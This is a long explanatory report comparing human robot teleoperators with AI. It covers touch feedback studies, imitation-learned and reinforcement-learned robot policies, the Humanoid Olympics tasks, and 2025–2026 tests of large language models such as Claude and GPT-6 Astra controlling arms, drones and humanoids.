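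The benefit may return in harder tasks. *Can you feel the force just right?* tested vibrating handles for keyhole surgery and found that they made novices gentler in every task and experienced surgeons gentler only in the advanced ones. Vibration is still a limited substitute for touch. Weber and Eichberger found that it helped people avoid excessive force but improved task performance by only 0.21.

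### Learning with feedback

People may perform better with touch feedback switched on without having learned faster. To test learning, researchers need to switch the feedback off again or compare how much practice people need with and without it to reach the same standard.

*Design and Validation of a Grasping Force Measuring Vibrotactile Feedback Add-On* tested a vibration warning on keyhole surgical instruments. People who had trained with the warning continued to grip more gently than the control group after it stopped. The researchers had expected trainees to become dependent on the warning instead.

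In *Simulation training with haptic feedback of instrument vibrations reduces resident workload*, 12 trainee surgeons did five simulated operations before operating on patients. Half of them felt the instruments' vibrations during the first four. This group reported a lower workload in the fifth simulation, when the feedback was off, but a lower reported workload doesn't show that they were more skilled.

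Neither experiment measured how much feedback reduces the number of hours or cases operators need to reach a plateau. Force feedback may improve operators' final performance more than it shortens their training, as the simulated weight seemed to do in Howard and Alvarez-Hidalgo's experiment.

### Professionals on force-reflecting arms

Nuclear engineers have used force-reflecting arms for decades, so their operators can show what people gain from long practice with force feedback. A remote-handling operator for the Joint European Torus, an experimental fusion reactor in England, could take up to two years to qualify fully.

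*Factors Influencing Operator Expertise in Bilateral Telerobotic Operations* compared six novices with four professionals at the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The professionals had about five years' experience and the novices averaged nine months, so the novices were not true beginners. Both groups used a pair of force-reflecting arms to slide a rod into a tube, tighten a bolt, uncoil a cable, guide a loop along a bent wire and sort blocks by weight.

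The professionals were faster, moved the arms more smoothly and took shorter paths. Novices mostly watched the camera view closest to what they would have seen in person, while professionals checked several angles to make up for the lack of depth.

The blocks looked alike, so operators had to sort them by feeling which was heavier. Surprisingly, the professionals made more mistakes than the novices. They explained in interviews that they were used to a different system whose arms added less resistance of their own. With only four professionals, the difference could be chance, but it suggests that people learn to read force through a particular machine and may misread it through another.

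The study shows that years of practice still bring large gains when operators have force feedback. Because every participant had it, we cannot tell how much the feedback itself contributed.

### Does dexterity require rich touch?

Brooks argues that humanoid robots trained mainly on video will not become dexterous. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors sensitive to light touch, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden to show what these receptors contribute. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

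Brooks argues that AI learned to recognise speech and images partly because engineers already knew how to capture, store and replay sound and pictures in forms that preserve what people need. Nobody has done this for touch, so Brooks thinks companies that record only how hands move are collecting the wrong data. Brooks expects profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, but has a commercial interest in the question as a founder of a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

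Forecasters who think touch matters less reply that people manage without much of it. With numb fingertips, people grip too hard and fumble quick movements, but they can still lift a glass filled to the brim without spilling it. Some people with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by sight. People also farm, weld and do construction work with a hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers that the wearer opens or closes by pulling a cable with the shoulder.

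The match videos show that losing fingertip sensation makes a delicate task much slower. But they involve only one woman, who had no time to adapt, so they don't show how much of the lost speed she could regain with practice. She also lit the match in the end, so the videos support the reply as well as Brooks's argument.

Hook users provide better evidence about the effects of practice, since many have had years of it. They can do a wide range of useful work with a very simple gripper, which supports the hardware claim for those tasks. But neither example involves a complete loss of touch. The woman could still feel the rest of her hand and the effort in her muscles, and a hook user can feel the cable's tension at the shoulder.

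The reply is also more convincing about doing tasks than about learning them. Most people who lose sensation in their hands already know from years of touch how objects slip, bend and stick. Their success shows that a skilled controller can work with little touch, but it does not show whether an AI could learn that skill from video alone. Brooks's conclusion is too strong if it means that robots need human-like touch for every task. Robots with simple grippers and cameras have since completed most of the household challenges that Brooks cited as examples of human dexterity.

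For forecasts, a missing sense of touch may matter mainly because it slows the work. A robot that takes four times as long as a person could still be worth using if it is cheap and works all night, but not if it has to keep up with a production line. If the robot has good force sensors, an AI might also be slowed less than a human operator, because it could read the sensors directly, whereas a person needs motors that push on their hand to feel the forces.

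Researchers have begun to build robot hands that record touch. Brooks describes a 2025 device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's, and sensors in its fingers and palm record contact. The wearer feels resistance at the finger joints but nothing on the skin. Each recording pairs a movement with what the robot hand touched, which video cannot capture. It omits the forces that the person feels and controls with their arm.

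## Robots trained on human operators' demonstrations

Companies train policies on recordings of teleoperation to do the same tasks without an operator. Some of these policies have performed the same tasks as human operators on the same kind of robot, which is the closest anyone has come to testing the skill claim directly.

### Learning by imitation

In imitation learning, operators repeat a task dozens or hundreds of times while software logs the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the operator's commands. Training adjusts the policy until it can predict the operator's next command from the images and joint positions at any moment. When the policy controls the robot, the robot carries out the predicted commands.

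Many leading policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually start with a model that has learned from text and images, pretrain it on demonstrations of many tasks by many robots, and then fine-tune it (train it further) on the task they want. The π0.6 model, from the start-up Physical Intelligence, predicts one second of movement at a time, as 50 small steps. *RL Token*, by Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, explains that the robot carries out only the first part of this plan, such as 20 steps, before the model makes a new plan from new camera images.

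Small errors can compound when a robot learns from demonstrations. Skilled operators rarely let a cup start to tip, so their demonstrations contain few examples of how to steady one. If the robot's policy moves the gripper slightly wrong, the gripper may reach a position that no demonstration covered, and the policy's next prediction is then likely to be worse.

Suppose a task has T steps and the policy has a probability ε of slipping at each one. It spends an average of εT steps off course if it recovers from every slip immediately, and roughly εT²/2 if it never recovers. With a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step, a 100-step task averages 0.1 steps off course with immediate recovery and about 5 without recovery. For a 200-step task, the averages are 0.2 and about 19. Long tasks are therefore especially hard for a policy trained on few examples of recovery.

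Operators' limitations also carry over to the policies trained on their demonstrations. *The Missing Touch* (2026) trained two policies to roll a peg, one on demonstrations by operators who had touch feedback and one on demonstrations by operators who didn't. The first policy needed 13 attempts to succeed 12 times, and the second needed 19. That difference could be due to chance, but the first policy was also clearly faster.

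Policies also copy their operators' slow pace, and running them faster causes mistakes. In *FreeSpeed* (2026), a humanoid succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at normal speed, 77.5% at double speed and 11.2% at four times normal speed. A corrected method kept success at about 94%, but the robot never went faster than about twice its original pace. *RePace* (2026) instead speeds up the demonstrations before training. This cut the average time for stacking cups from 41.6 seconds to 21.4, with one fewer success in 32 attempts. Much of the original slowness therefore came from how operators demonstrated the task.

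### Corrections and practice

Human corrections help with compounding errors. An operator watches the policy work, takes over when it starts to go wrong, and demonstrates a recovery. The policy then trains on examples from the situations its own mistakes create.

Reinforcement learning can take a policy beyond its teachers because it rewards results instead of resemblance to a demonstration. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a method called Recap. The robot attempts a task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes steps in to correct it. A second model, the value function, learns to estimate how many steps remain before the robot succeeds. Leaving out some scaling, the value of a stretch of movement is:

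A = R_before − R_after − N

R_before and R_after are the estimated steps remaining before and after the movement, and N is the number of steps it took. Suppose the estimate falls from 100 to 50 after 30 steps. The robot is 20 steps ahead of the estimate, so A is 20. If the estimate falls only to 90, A is −20. Recap uses this score to label movements as good or bad, then trains the policy on both kinds with their labels. When the robot is in use, the software gives the policy the "good" label so that it produces movements of that kind.

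This method more than doubled successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. These gains are relative to earlier versions of the policy, so they don't show whether the policy had become better than a human operator.

Xu and colleagues use a lighter method for the most delicate part of a task, leaving the large model unchanged and training a small network to adjust its suggested movements. The success rate on a difficult screw-insertion task rose from 20% to 65%. Earlier systems had also learned precise tasks within hours of robot time, but Xu and colleagues note that those systems typically trained small policies that lacked the broad knowledge of a vision-language-action model.

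### Policies and operators on the same robot

The small network has plugged in an Ethernet cable faster than operators. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives median times of 146 control steps for operators (about 2.9 seconds at 50 steps per second), 228 for the original policy (about 4.6 seconds) and 66 for the policy after practice (about 1.3 seconds). Half of the practised policy's attempts were faster than any of the operators' demonstrations. The practice took two hours, including only 15 minutes of robot data.

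This comparison covers only the insertion, not picking up the cable. The operators were also recording demonstrations, and might have gone faster if speed had been their goal.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) makes a broader comparison between six operators and a series of policies controlling two-armed AgiBot G2 robots. The five tasks were arranging flowers, folding T-shirts, plugging in a phone charger, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. The researchers tested the policies on two robots that had supplied no training data. Each success rate in the table is an average across the five tasks, with 120 attempts at each.

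| Who or what controlled the robot | Average success |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on demonstrations | 36% |
| The same policy after operators' corrections | 81% |
| Human operators | 81% |
| The policy after learning from the robots' own attempts | 97% |

Demonstrations and corrections brought the policy to about the operators' level, and practice raised it well above that. During practice, people only reset the objects and marked each attempt as a success or failure. Software searched for successful attempts that resembled the moments before a failure, and the policy trained on those more often.

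The scoring may have favoured the policy. Doing the steps in the wrong order counted as failure, and going more than eight seconds without progress also did in most tasks. An operator who stopped to think or changed the order could fail despite being able to finish the job. The comparison also measured success, not speed.

In the last stage, 96 robots practiced phone packing for about seven hours, or roughly 660 robot-hours in total, and success rose from 79% to 98%. With 16 robots practicing for the same time, success reached only 87%. With eight, the policy ended up worse than it started.

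### The Humanoid Olympics

Robotics companies usually choose the tasks they demonstrate, but in September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 for them in General Robots' *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. Holson complained that robot sports contests ignore the chores people want robots to help with. The tasks covered doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet or greasy jobs, with bronze, silver and gold medals in each category. Holson performed the tasks to demonstrate them.

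In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had expected the hardest tasks to take a year to a year and a half. Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of the list within three and a half months. Scientific American counts 11 completed tasks, while Understanding AI counts 10. The difference is probably the orange-peeling task, which Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) does not count because the robot used a tool, which was against the rules.

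The robot's gripper could not peel the orange unaided. It was also too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, which ruled out the hardest laundry task. In both cases the robot's body was the obstacle, so a better policy would not have helped.

The policies succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, and Understanding AI reports that the robot took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. Most tasks required less than nine hours of new demonstrations. Turning a sock inside out took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours. These few hours were enough only because the main model had already been trained on extensive robot data. When Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a model that had learned from images and text but not from robots, that model never completed a task.

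The robots had no force sensors, though Holson had expected tasks such as spreading peanut butter and using a key to require them. Cameras near the fingers showed the knife bending and the bread squashing, which was enough to judge the force. The success rate was 52%, so touch sensing could still help a lot.

In April 2026, the Chinese company Xingdong Era announced faster times on three of the tasks. According to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), the company's robot peeled the orange without tools, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot.

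Holson released a harder set of tasks in January 2026, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI reported that, to its knowledge, no one had announced a solution to any of them. Holson previously thought home robots were at least 15 years away, but now thinks they are at least six years away.

### Speed, reliability and new settings

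*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reviewed what robots could do without human control. It found that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but results varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Speed compared with a person | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Close to human | Over 99% |
| Folding napkins | About 60% as fast | 99.4% |
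| Sorting packages | About 4 times slower | Over 95% |
| Threading shoelaces | About 5 times slower | 83% |

These comparisons are with people using their own hands. Zhou and colleagues' operators typically took seven to ten times as long to do a task through a robot as with their bare hands. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a policy that is five times slower than a person may be no slower than an operator controlling the same robot. Slow policies are therefore weaker evidence against the skill claim than they first seem.

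Rivière and Denain consider transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks, a bigger obstacle than speed. A robot can make up for slow work by running for long hours, but longer hours don't help if it fails with unfamiliar plates. Most demonstrations in the review took place in settings where the robot had trained. One of the better results on transfer is from Physical Intelligence, whose robot folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home.

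Progress on transfer has been uneven. Holson estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. Understanding AI describes a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that needs about five minutes of training for each new product. Pete Florence, head of the start-up Generalist, says his company has basically solved the problem of changing backgrounds. But a robot trained to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip might still fail if the backpack has buckles.

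Rintamaki forecast in *The One Nine Thesis* that robots could handle general tasks at human speed with 90% reliability by the end of 2026. Results from November 2026 suggest that ordinary fine-tuning does not reach that reliability. The unmodified policy in *RePace* succeeded in 63% to 81% of attempts at three simple tasks.

### How much practice for a new robot?

Policies can carry some skills from one robot body to another. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. It had learned to fold laundry from recordings of a smaller robot, and its training data showed the industrial arms doing other jobs but never laundry. Ten operators, with an average of 375 hours of experience, also folded shirts with these arms for the first time. The model and the operators both succeeded about 80% of the time. The model also changed its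 technique, gripping the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the smaller robot had often tilted the gripper.

The operators had no warm-up and only three attempts each. Ten minutes of training made a large difference in Lenz and colleagues' experiment, so these operators might soon have outperformed the policy. The result shows that a policy can match experienced people the first time they use a robot for a particular task, but not that it would match them after both had practised, or that it could control a body it had not been trained on.

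When skills do not transfer, developers collect new demonstrations. In *TouchBridge* (2026), a pretrained model reached an average success rate of 77.5% after training on 60 robot demonstrations per task. It reached 72.5% with demonstrations converted from recordings of human hands, which were much faster to collect. The policies in *FreeSpeed* used 50 demonstrations per task. Developers may soon need fewer demonstrations. In August 2026, Generalist announced that its latest model could complete a new task after one human demonstration, and Skild AI announced the same soon afterward for tasks of up to ten minutes.

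People usually need less practice than this with a particular robot. The students who tried Mobile ALOHA approached an expert's speed within five attempts, but they already had about two decades of experience with their own hands. Someone awake for 16 hours a day accumulates about 117,000 waking hours in 20 years, while Amin and colleagues pretrained their model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. So the model's total experience is not obviously larger than a person's, although the two kinds of hours are very different.

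A company can also copy a trained policy to every robot of the same model, whereas each new operator has to practise. The phone-packing policy was trained on data from 96 robots and worked on two others that had contributed no data.

### Where operators remain ahead

Policies now outperform operators on some short tasks that the policies can practise many times, such as plugging in a cable or packing a phone. Operators are still better at tasks that nobody has prepared the robot for. When Physical Intelligence asked its model π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the model made a few false starts and did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several coached attempts, the developers trained another model to give the instructions, and the robot could then do the task without a human coach or new demonstrations from an operator.

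People also help when a policy makes mistakes. In *SAPS* (2026), 13 people shared control of a real robot arm with a pretrained policy. They succeeded more often this way than the policy did alone or than they did without its help, and they had to intervene less than half of the time.

These robots also struggle with long tasks. Holson's January set includes tasks he calls "long horizon", such as frying an egg, but none takes a person more than five minutes. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's latest model could keep up to 15 minutes of its own actions in memory, and that policies were not yet reliable enough to string together tens or hundreds of different subtasks. Surgeons operating a robot from a console routinely string together that many for more than two hours.

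Companies that deploy robots therefore still rely on people to handle exceptions. Rivière and Denain describe cleaning robots from Loki Robotics that worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, with operators taking over in many unusual situations. Amazon's warehouse picking robot also requests human help when it can't handle an item.

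## General-purpose AI models at the controls

Robot policies need large amounts of robot data to learn tasks such as folding a shirt. The argument from human operators is about AI with broad abilities that takes over an unfamiliar robot much as a new operator would. The closest existing examples are large language models (LLMs) such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, which take in text and images and write text and code.

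Until recently, engineers mostly used LLMs as planners. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes SayCan, a 2022 Google system in which an LLM broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into small steps, while other software moved the robot. Researchers have since begun to let LLMs control robots directly.

### Programming a robot dog

In August 2025, Anthropic asked eight of its researchers, none with much robotics experience, to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). It randomly divided them into two teams, one with Claude's help and one without. Both teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's hand controller. They then had to connect their laptops to the robot's camera and laser scanner, write a program for driving it, and make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

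The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. Online sources had several methods and some wrong advice, and the team without Claude discarded the easiest method and eventually needed a hint. But the team without Claude wrote its driving program faster.

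The Claude model of the time, Opus 4.1, could not do the tasks alone. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave them to the newer Opus 4.7 in a follow-up also titled *Project Fetch*. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four programming tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first instructions and approved the model's commands.

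This is strong evidence that a general model can quickly get an unfamiliar machine working, but weaker evidence for the speed claim. The robot is a commercial product that people discuss online, so Opus 4.7's training data may have included much of the necessary information. Also, none of the four tasks required fine control of the robot's movements.

With the hand controller and some practice, people could gently nudge the ball back to the patch of artificial grass where the robot had started, changing the next push when the ball rolled off course. Claude's programs could bring the robot up behind the ball and knock it, but could not control where the ball went.

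People and Claude had slightly different tasks, since people steered by hand and Claude had to write a program to steer. The human team that got as far as writing such a program also failed, but a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded.

Tests with a drone gave similar results. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, models wrote software for a small drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, split the job into five parts and compared the models' software with software that its staff had written with AI help. In the best of ten simulated runs, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the staff's software on four parts, but on average it did so on only three. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the staff's software did. But it had made a faulty map of the office, and it flew the drone into a wall that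 it had mistaken for a doorway.

### Four ways to control a robot

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) tested 12 models, mostly in simulation, on simple control problems, a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The results depended as much on how the model controlled the robot as on which model it was.

| Method | What the model does | What the best models achieved |
|---|---|---|
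| Direct control | Chooses each motor force or gripper movement | Completed 5.5% of arm tasks |
| Code | Writes a program that controls the robot | Balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds |
| Training a policy | Designs the training of a small policy, then runs it | Trained competent policies for the four-legged robot, but none that could stand the humanoid up |
| Supervising a policy | Gives commands to a ready-made policy, or corrects it | Completed simple navigation tasks and many more arm tasks |

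The direct arm tests resembled ordinary teleoperation. The model chose how the gripper should move, received new camera images and force readings, and chose again. Each model attempted 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, five times each. Claude Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes in 200 attempts, and many models had none. Newer models were generally better at reaching, touching and grasping the right object, though they still rarely completed a task.

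LLMs did far better on the same tasks with help from MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the LLM could accept, edit or replace it. But every LLM made MolmoAct less successful than it was alone. Mythos Preview reduced its success more than two older Claude models did, because it overruled good proposals too often. In *SAPS*, people who shared control with a policy made it more successful than it was alone.

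The LLMs were more useful when the policy performed poorly. Berman and colleagues invented three tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, and Mythos Preview completed a substantial share of them. They ran only 36 trials of these tasks with each model, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Some of the failures have little bearing on the skill claim. No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position, but human operators do not set the forces in a humanoid's legs either. They indicate where the robot should go, and software keeps it upright. The fairer comparisons are moving a gripper, which general models still did poorly in July 2026, and steering a robot that can already walk, which they did unreliably.

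### How fast the models respond

A legged robot needs about 83 new commands a second to stay upright under direct control. Berman and colleagues found that models responding without extended reasoning produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so they would have to be roughly 200 to 400 times faster to keep the robot upright.

The team therefore paused the simulation while a model chose its next command, both for the legged robots and for the simple control problems. Without the pause, every model would have failed because it responded too slowly. The results are estimates of what these models could do if they ran much faster, and nobody could reproduce them on a real robot today. With extended reasoning, two of the Claude models were even slower, typically taking 15 to 60 seconds to respond, and their results seldom improved.

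According to the tracking model for human operators under delay, the fastest back-and-forth movement a controller can safely follow lasts about eight times its total delay. For a delay of 2.5 to 5 seconds, that would be 20 to 40 seconds, so an AI model in direct control would have to move and wait, much like a person on Earth operating a manipulator on the Moon.

Writing code avoids much of the problem, because the program runs at full speed once the model has written it. Code also seems to have advantages besides speed, because models balanced the four-legged robot more easily with a program than by choosing each force, even though the simulation paused while they chose. Code can work well for arms too. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes CaP-Agent0, a system that used only basic functions and matched or beat human-written code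 on four of seven tasks. The drawback is that the model must anticipate what might go wrong while the program runs.

The models rarely finished the tasks with the arm even though they had time to respond, so slow responses do not explain these failures. Berman and colleagues did not pause the simulation for those tests because an arm on a fixed base does not fall over while a model responds.

### Losing track of the robot

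Berman and colleagues improved the arm results by adding a small red cross to the picture from the gripper's camera. The model could move the cross and look up what object was at that point and how far away it was. On ten of the kitchen tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50).

Coloured depth maps made little difference, although they contained much of the same information. The models apparently struggled to extract exact distances from a picture, but could use them when given them as numbers. They also steered the four-legged robot better with a compass that gave its heading in degrees. Some of the 94% of failures without the pointing aid must therefore have come from not knowing where things were, a problem human operators also have when their camera view is poor.

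Even with help, models had trouble keeping track of the robot's position over longer distances. Berman and colleagues had several models steer a real four-legged robot once around an office corridor using its camera. None completed the loop with any of the software the team gave them. Some steered the robot past the opening to the next corridor. Others turned it too far or not far enough, lost track of where it was, and steered it back the way it had come.

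In another test, the robot had to find a table marked with a blue X. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, saw the table's reflection in a glass door and steered the robot towards the door until someone stopped it. With Claude Opus 4.6 in control, the robot walked into a small bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. The model had noticed the bin but judged it to be out of the way.

These trials were informal, and Berman and colleagues did not test people with the same camera and commands as the models. An earlier experiment, Butter-Bench, made that comparison. According to *LLM robots can't pass butter*, people steered a household delivery robot from a computer exactly as the models had to. The models did very badly, and people generally did much better. The skill claim needs comparisons of this kind, but Butter-Bench tested models from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the best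 models of late 2026.

### Learning from practice

Newer models improve more when they get another try. Berman and colleagues invented TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game that no model could have seen in training, in which the player uses flippers to keep a ball in the air. Older and newer models did about equally well on their first attempts at this game and at balancing a pendulum, but most of the newer Claude models then improved much more. Mythos Preview was an exception because it often balanced the pendulum well from the start.

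The improvement seems to depend mostly on recent turns. In some of the arm tests, the researchers deleted most of the record of past turns, leaving only the first 10 and the latest 6 or 12. A model that was gradually building a detailed understanding of the arm should have got worse. Only Opus 4.6 got worse by a statistically significant amount, and some weaker models improved, perhaps because the long record had confused them.

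The participants in Howard and Alvarez-Hidalgo's experiment came back on the second day with the skill they had learned on the first. But an LLM's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can carry over only what its record or notes contain.

Berman and colleagues also tested whether practice helped with a navigation task without a camera. The model saw a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to list all the robot's movements in advance. Most models failed without practice. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, and Opus models improved more gradually over several. On a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, despite 20 practice runs.

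Berman and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a particular sequence of commands rather than how to plan a route. The models' results on the hard course are limited evidence against the speed claim, though, because the paper gives no human results for comparison. People might also fail the course, since small errors in distance and direction add up when the operator cannot look.

### Learning unfamiliar games

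A general-purpose AI model has learned faster than people in a test that did not involve a robot. The test, ARC-AGI-3 from the organisation ARC Prize, is a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out what each control does, what the goal is and how to reach it. People operating an unfamiliar machine also have to work out what each control does.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra, released in September 2026, with about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

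Counting actions is a sensible way to compare how much practice people and AI need, because each action adds one piece of experience. Astra learned these games in fewer actions than a typical person. This is the best evidence so far for the general idea behind the speed claim.

The result depended heavily on memory. Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to write, but it reached 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between turns. Astra wrote its notes on each game in a kind of compact algebra, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

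A robot's behavior is much harder to capture in such notes. The games change only when the player acts, and they follow fixed rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. But a robot's gripper can receive the right command and still drop a cup. ARC Prize itself stresses that the games lack the complexity of the real world.

Astra is also newer than any model Berman and colleagues tested, so some of the contrast with their results may come from differences between the models rather than between games and robots.

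### Astra and newer models on robots

Astra was much better at controlling robots than earlier LLMs. Williams describes how Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The painting was very good after five attempts. Astra also briefly led RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5. It did this by choosing exact gripper positions, which earlier LLMs had been bad at.

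Astra's success rate was much lower on tasks that required precision. In *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The bowl task tolerates an error of several centimetres, whereas the slot task requires careful alignment and control of force. When Astra tried to control a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands a second, it could not keep up, and the attempt lasted only five seconds.

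In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested Astra on a real two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. Astra chose and moved the right object in 90% of attempts when it worked from camera images and controlled the movements itself, compared with 30% for conventional control software. On a simpler test, Astra succeeded only 25% of the time when it had to pick ready-made movements from written descriptions. Abstract commands had helped the models in Berman and colleagues' tests, but they may do a newer model more harm than good if they prevent it from using visual information.

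General-purpose models showed a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses in a simulated competition. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.3% and Astra 76.0%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon behind them. All four beat specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to a specialised policy at general handling tasks, such as opening doors and pouring.

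In one failure, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. Astra also did better with a full record of its earlier actions, putting a block into a box in all four layouts, compared with two without the record. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it.

The most recent test is *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis published in late November. It covers ten tasks with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout. The table shows the three highest scores, which include credit for partial success.

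| Model | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into a washing machine.

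Those scores reflect learning that carried over to new scenes, which is more than Berman and colleagues found on their hard navigation course. The two tests used different tasks, so their results can't be used to measure exactly how much the models improved in between. Artificial Analysis also gives no human scores. The Mobile ALOHA students, who also had five attempts at each task, are not a fair comparison because they used a real robot with copy arms and repeated the same task in the same place.

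Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks into an index of how likely one policy is to beat another. The best policy's odds improved more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before. A ninefold improvement would take a policy from winning half its contests against a given rival to winning nine in ten. LLMs now hold the top two places, ahead of every specialised robot policy.

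Playground also finds that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. On the five benchmarks it has followed longest, the best policy completes 43% of tasks at least 80% of the time, up from 25% three months earlier. Playground calculates that if this pace continues, the top system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark within a year. Three months is a short basis for a one-year projection, especially since much of the gain came from two families of models.

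Some people in the industry expect even faster progress. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026) reports that Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, thinks robots may be able to tidy a room on request by the end of 2026 or in 2027. A system called HomeBody already does part of this. *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (智东西, 2026) describes a real G1 that gathered coffee bags, threw away a milk carton and fetched medicine from a drawer. Astra decided what to do and used a library of ready-made movement skills to do it. The robot was slow, so the videos were heavily sped up.

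That division of labour suits LLMs' strengths. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that general-purpose models are good enough for tasks that consist mainly of deliberate planning. Combining Astra with a specialised policy has not solved the other tasks. Astra and the π0.5 policy together succeeded in 48% of attempts on part of RoboDojo, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026).

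### One model for many robots

If general models become good operators, their skill could spread very quickly. Isola (2026) points out in *Robot-Use Agents* that most robots now run their own software, which engineers adapt to each type of machine. An LLM runs in a data centre and is not specific to any robot. It could use any internet-connected machine as a tool, without new sensors, motors or chips, and every connected machine would benefit when the model improved.

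Isola, writing in the week of Astra's release, cites early tests by Robocurve, which evaluates AI on real robots, and Waddle Labs, which builds agents to control them. Isola acknowledges that LLMs still perform far worse than dedicated systems, but expects them to bring some ability to a great many machines that have none.

In Artificial Analysis's test, the model wrote files during practice, and each scored episode began with a copy of them. A company could share a model's practice with every robot of the same type by copying such files, as it can with a trained policy.

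Isola names latency and reliability as the main limits. A model in a data centre takes time to produce commands and then has to send them over a network, so it loses one advantage that an AI on board the robot would have over a remote human. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes and far too large to run on a robot. Shen expects robots to keep a small model on board in case the connection fails. Using Astra to move one object would also be expensive, since Toropov paid about $5 for each attempt.

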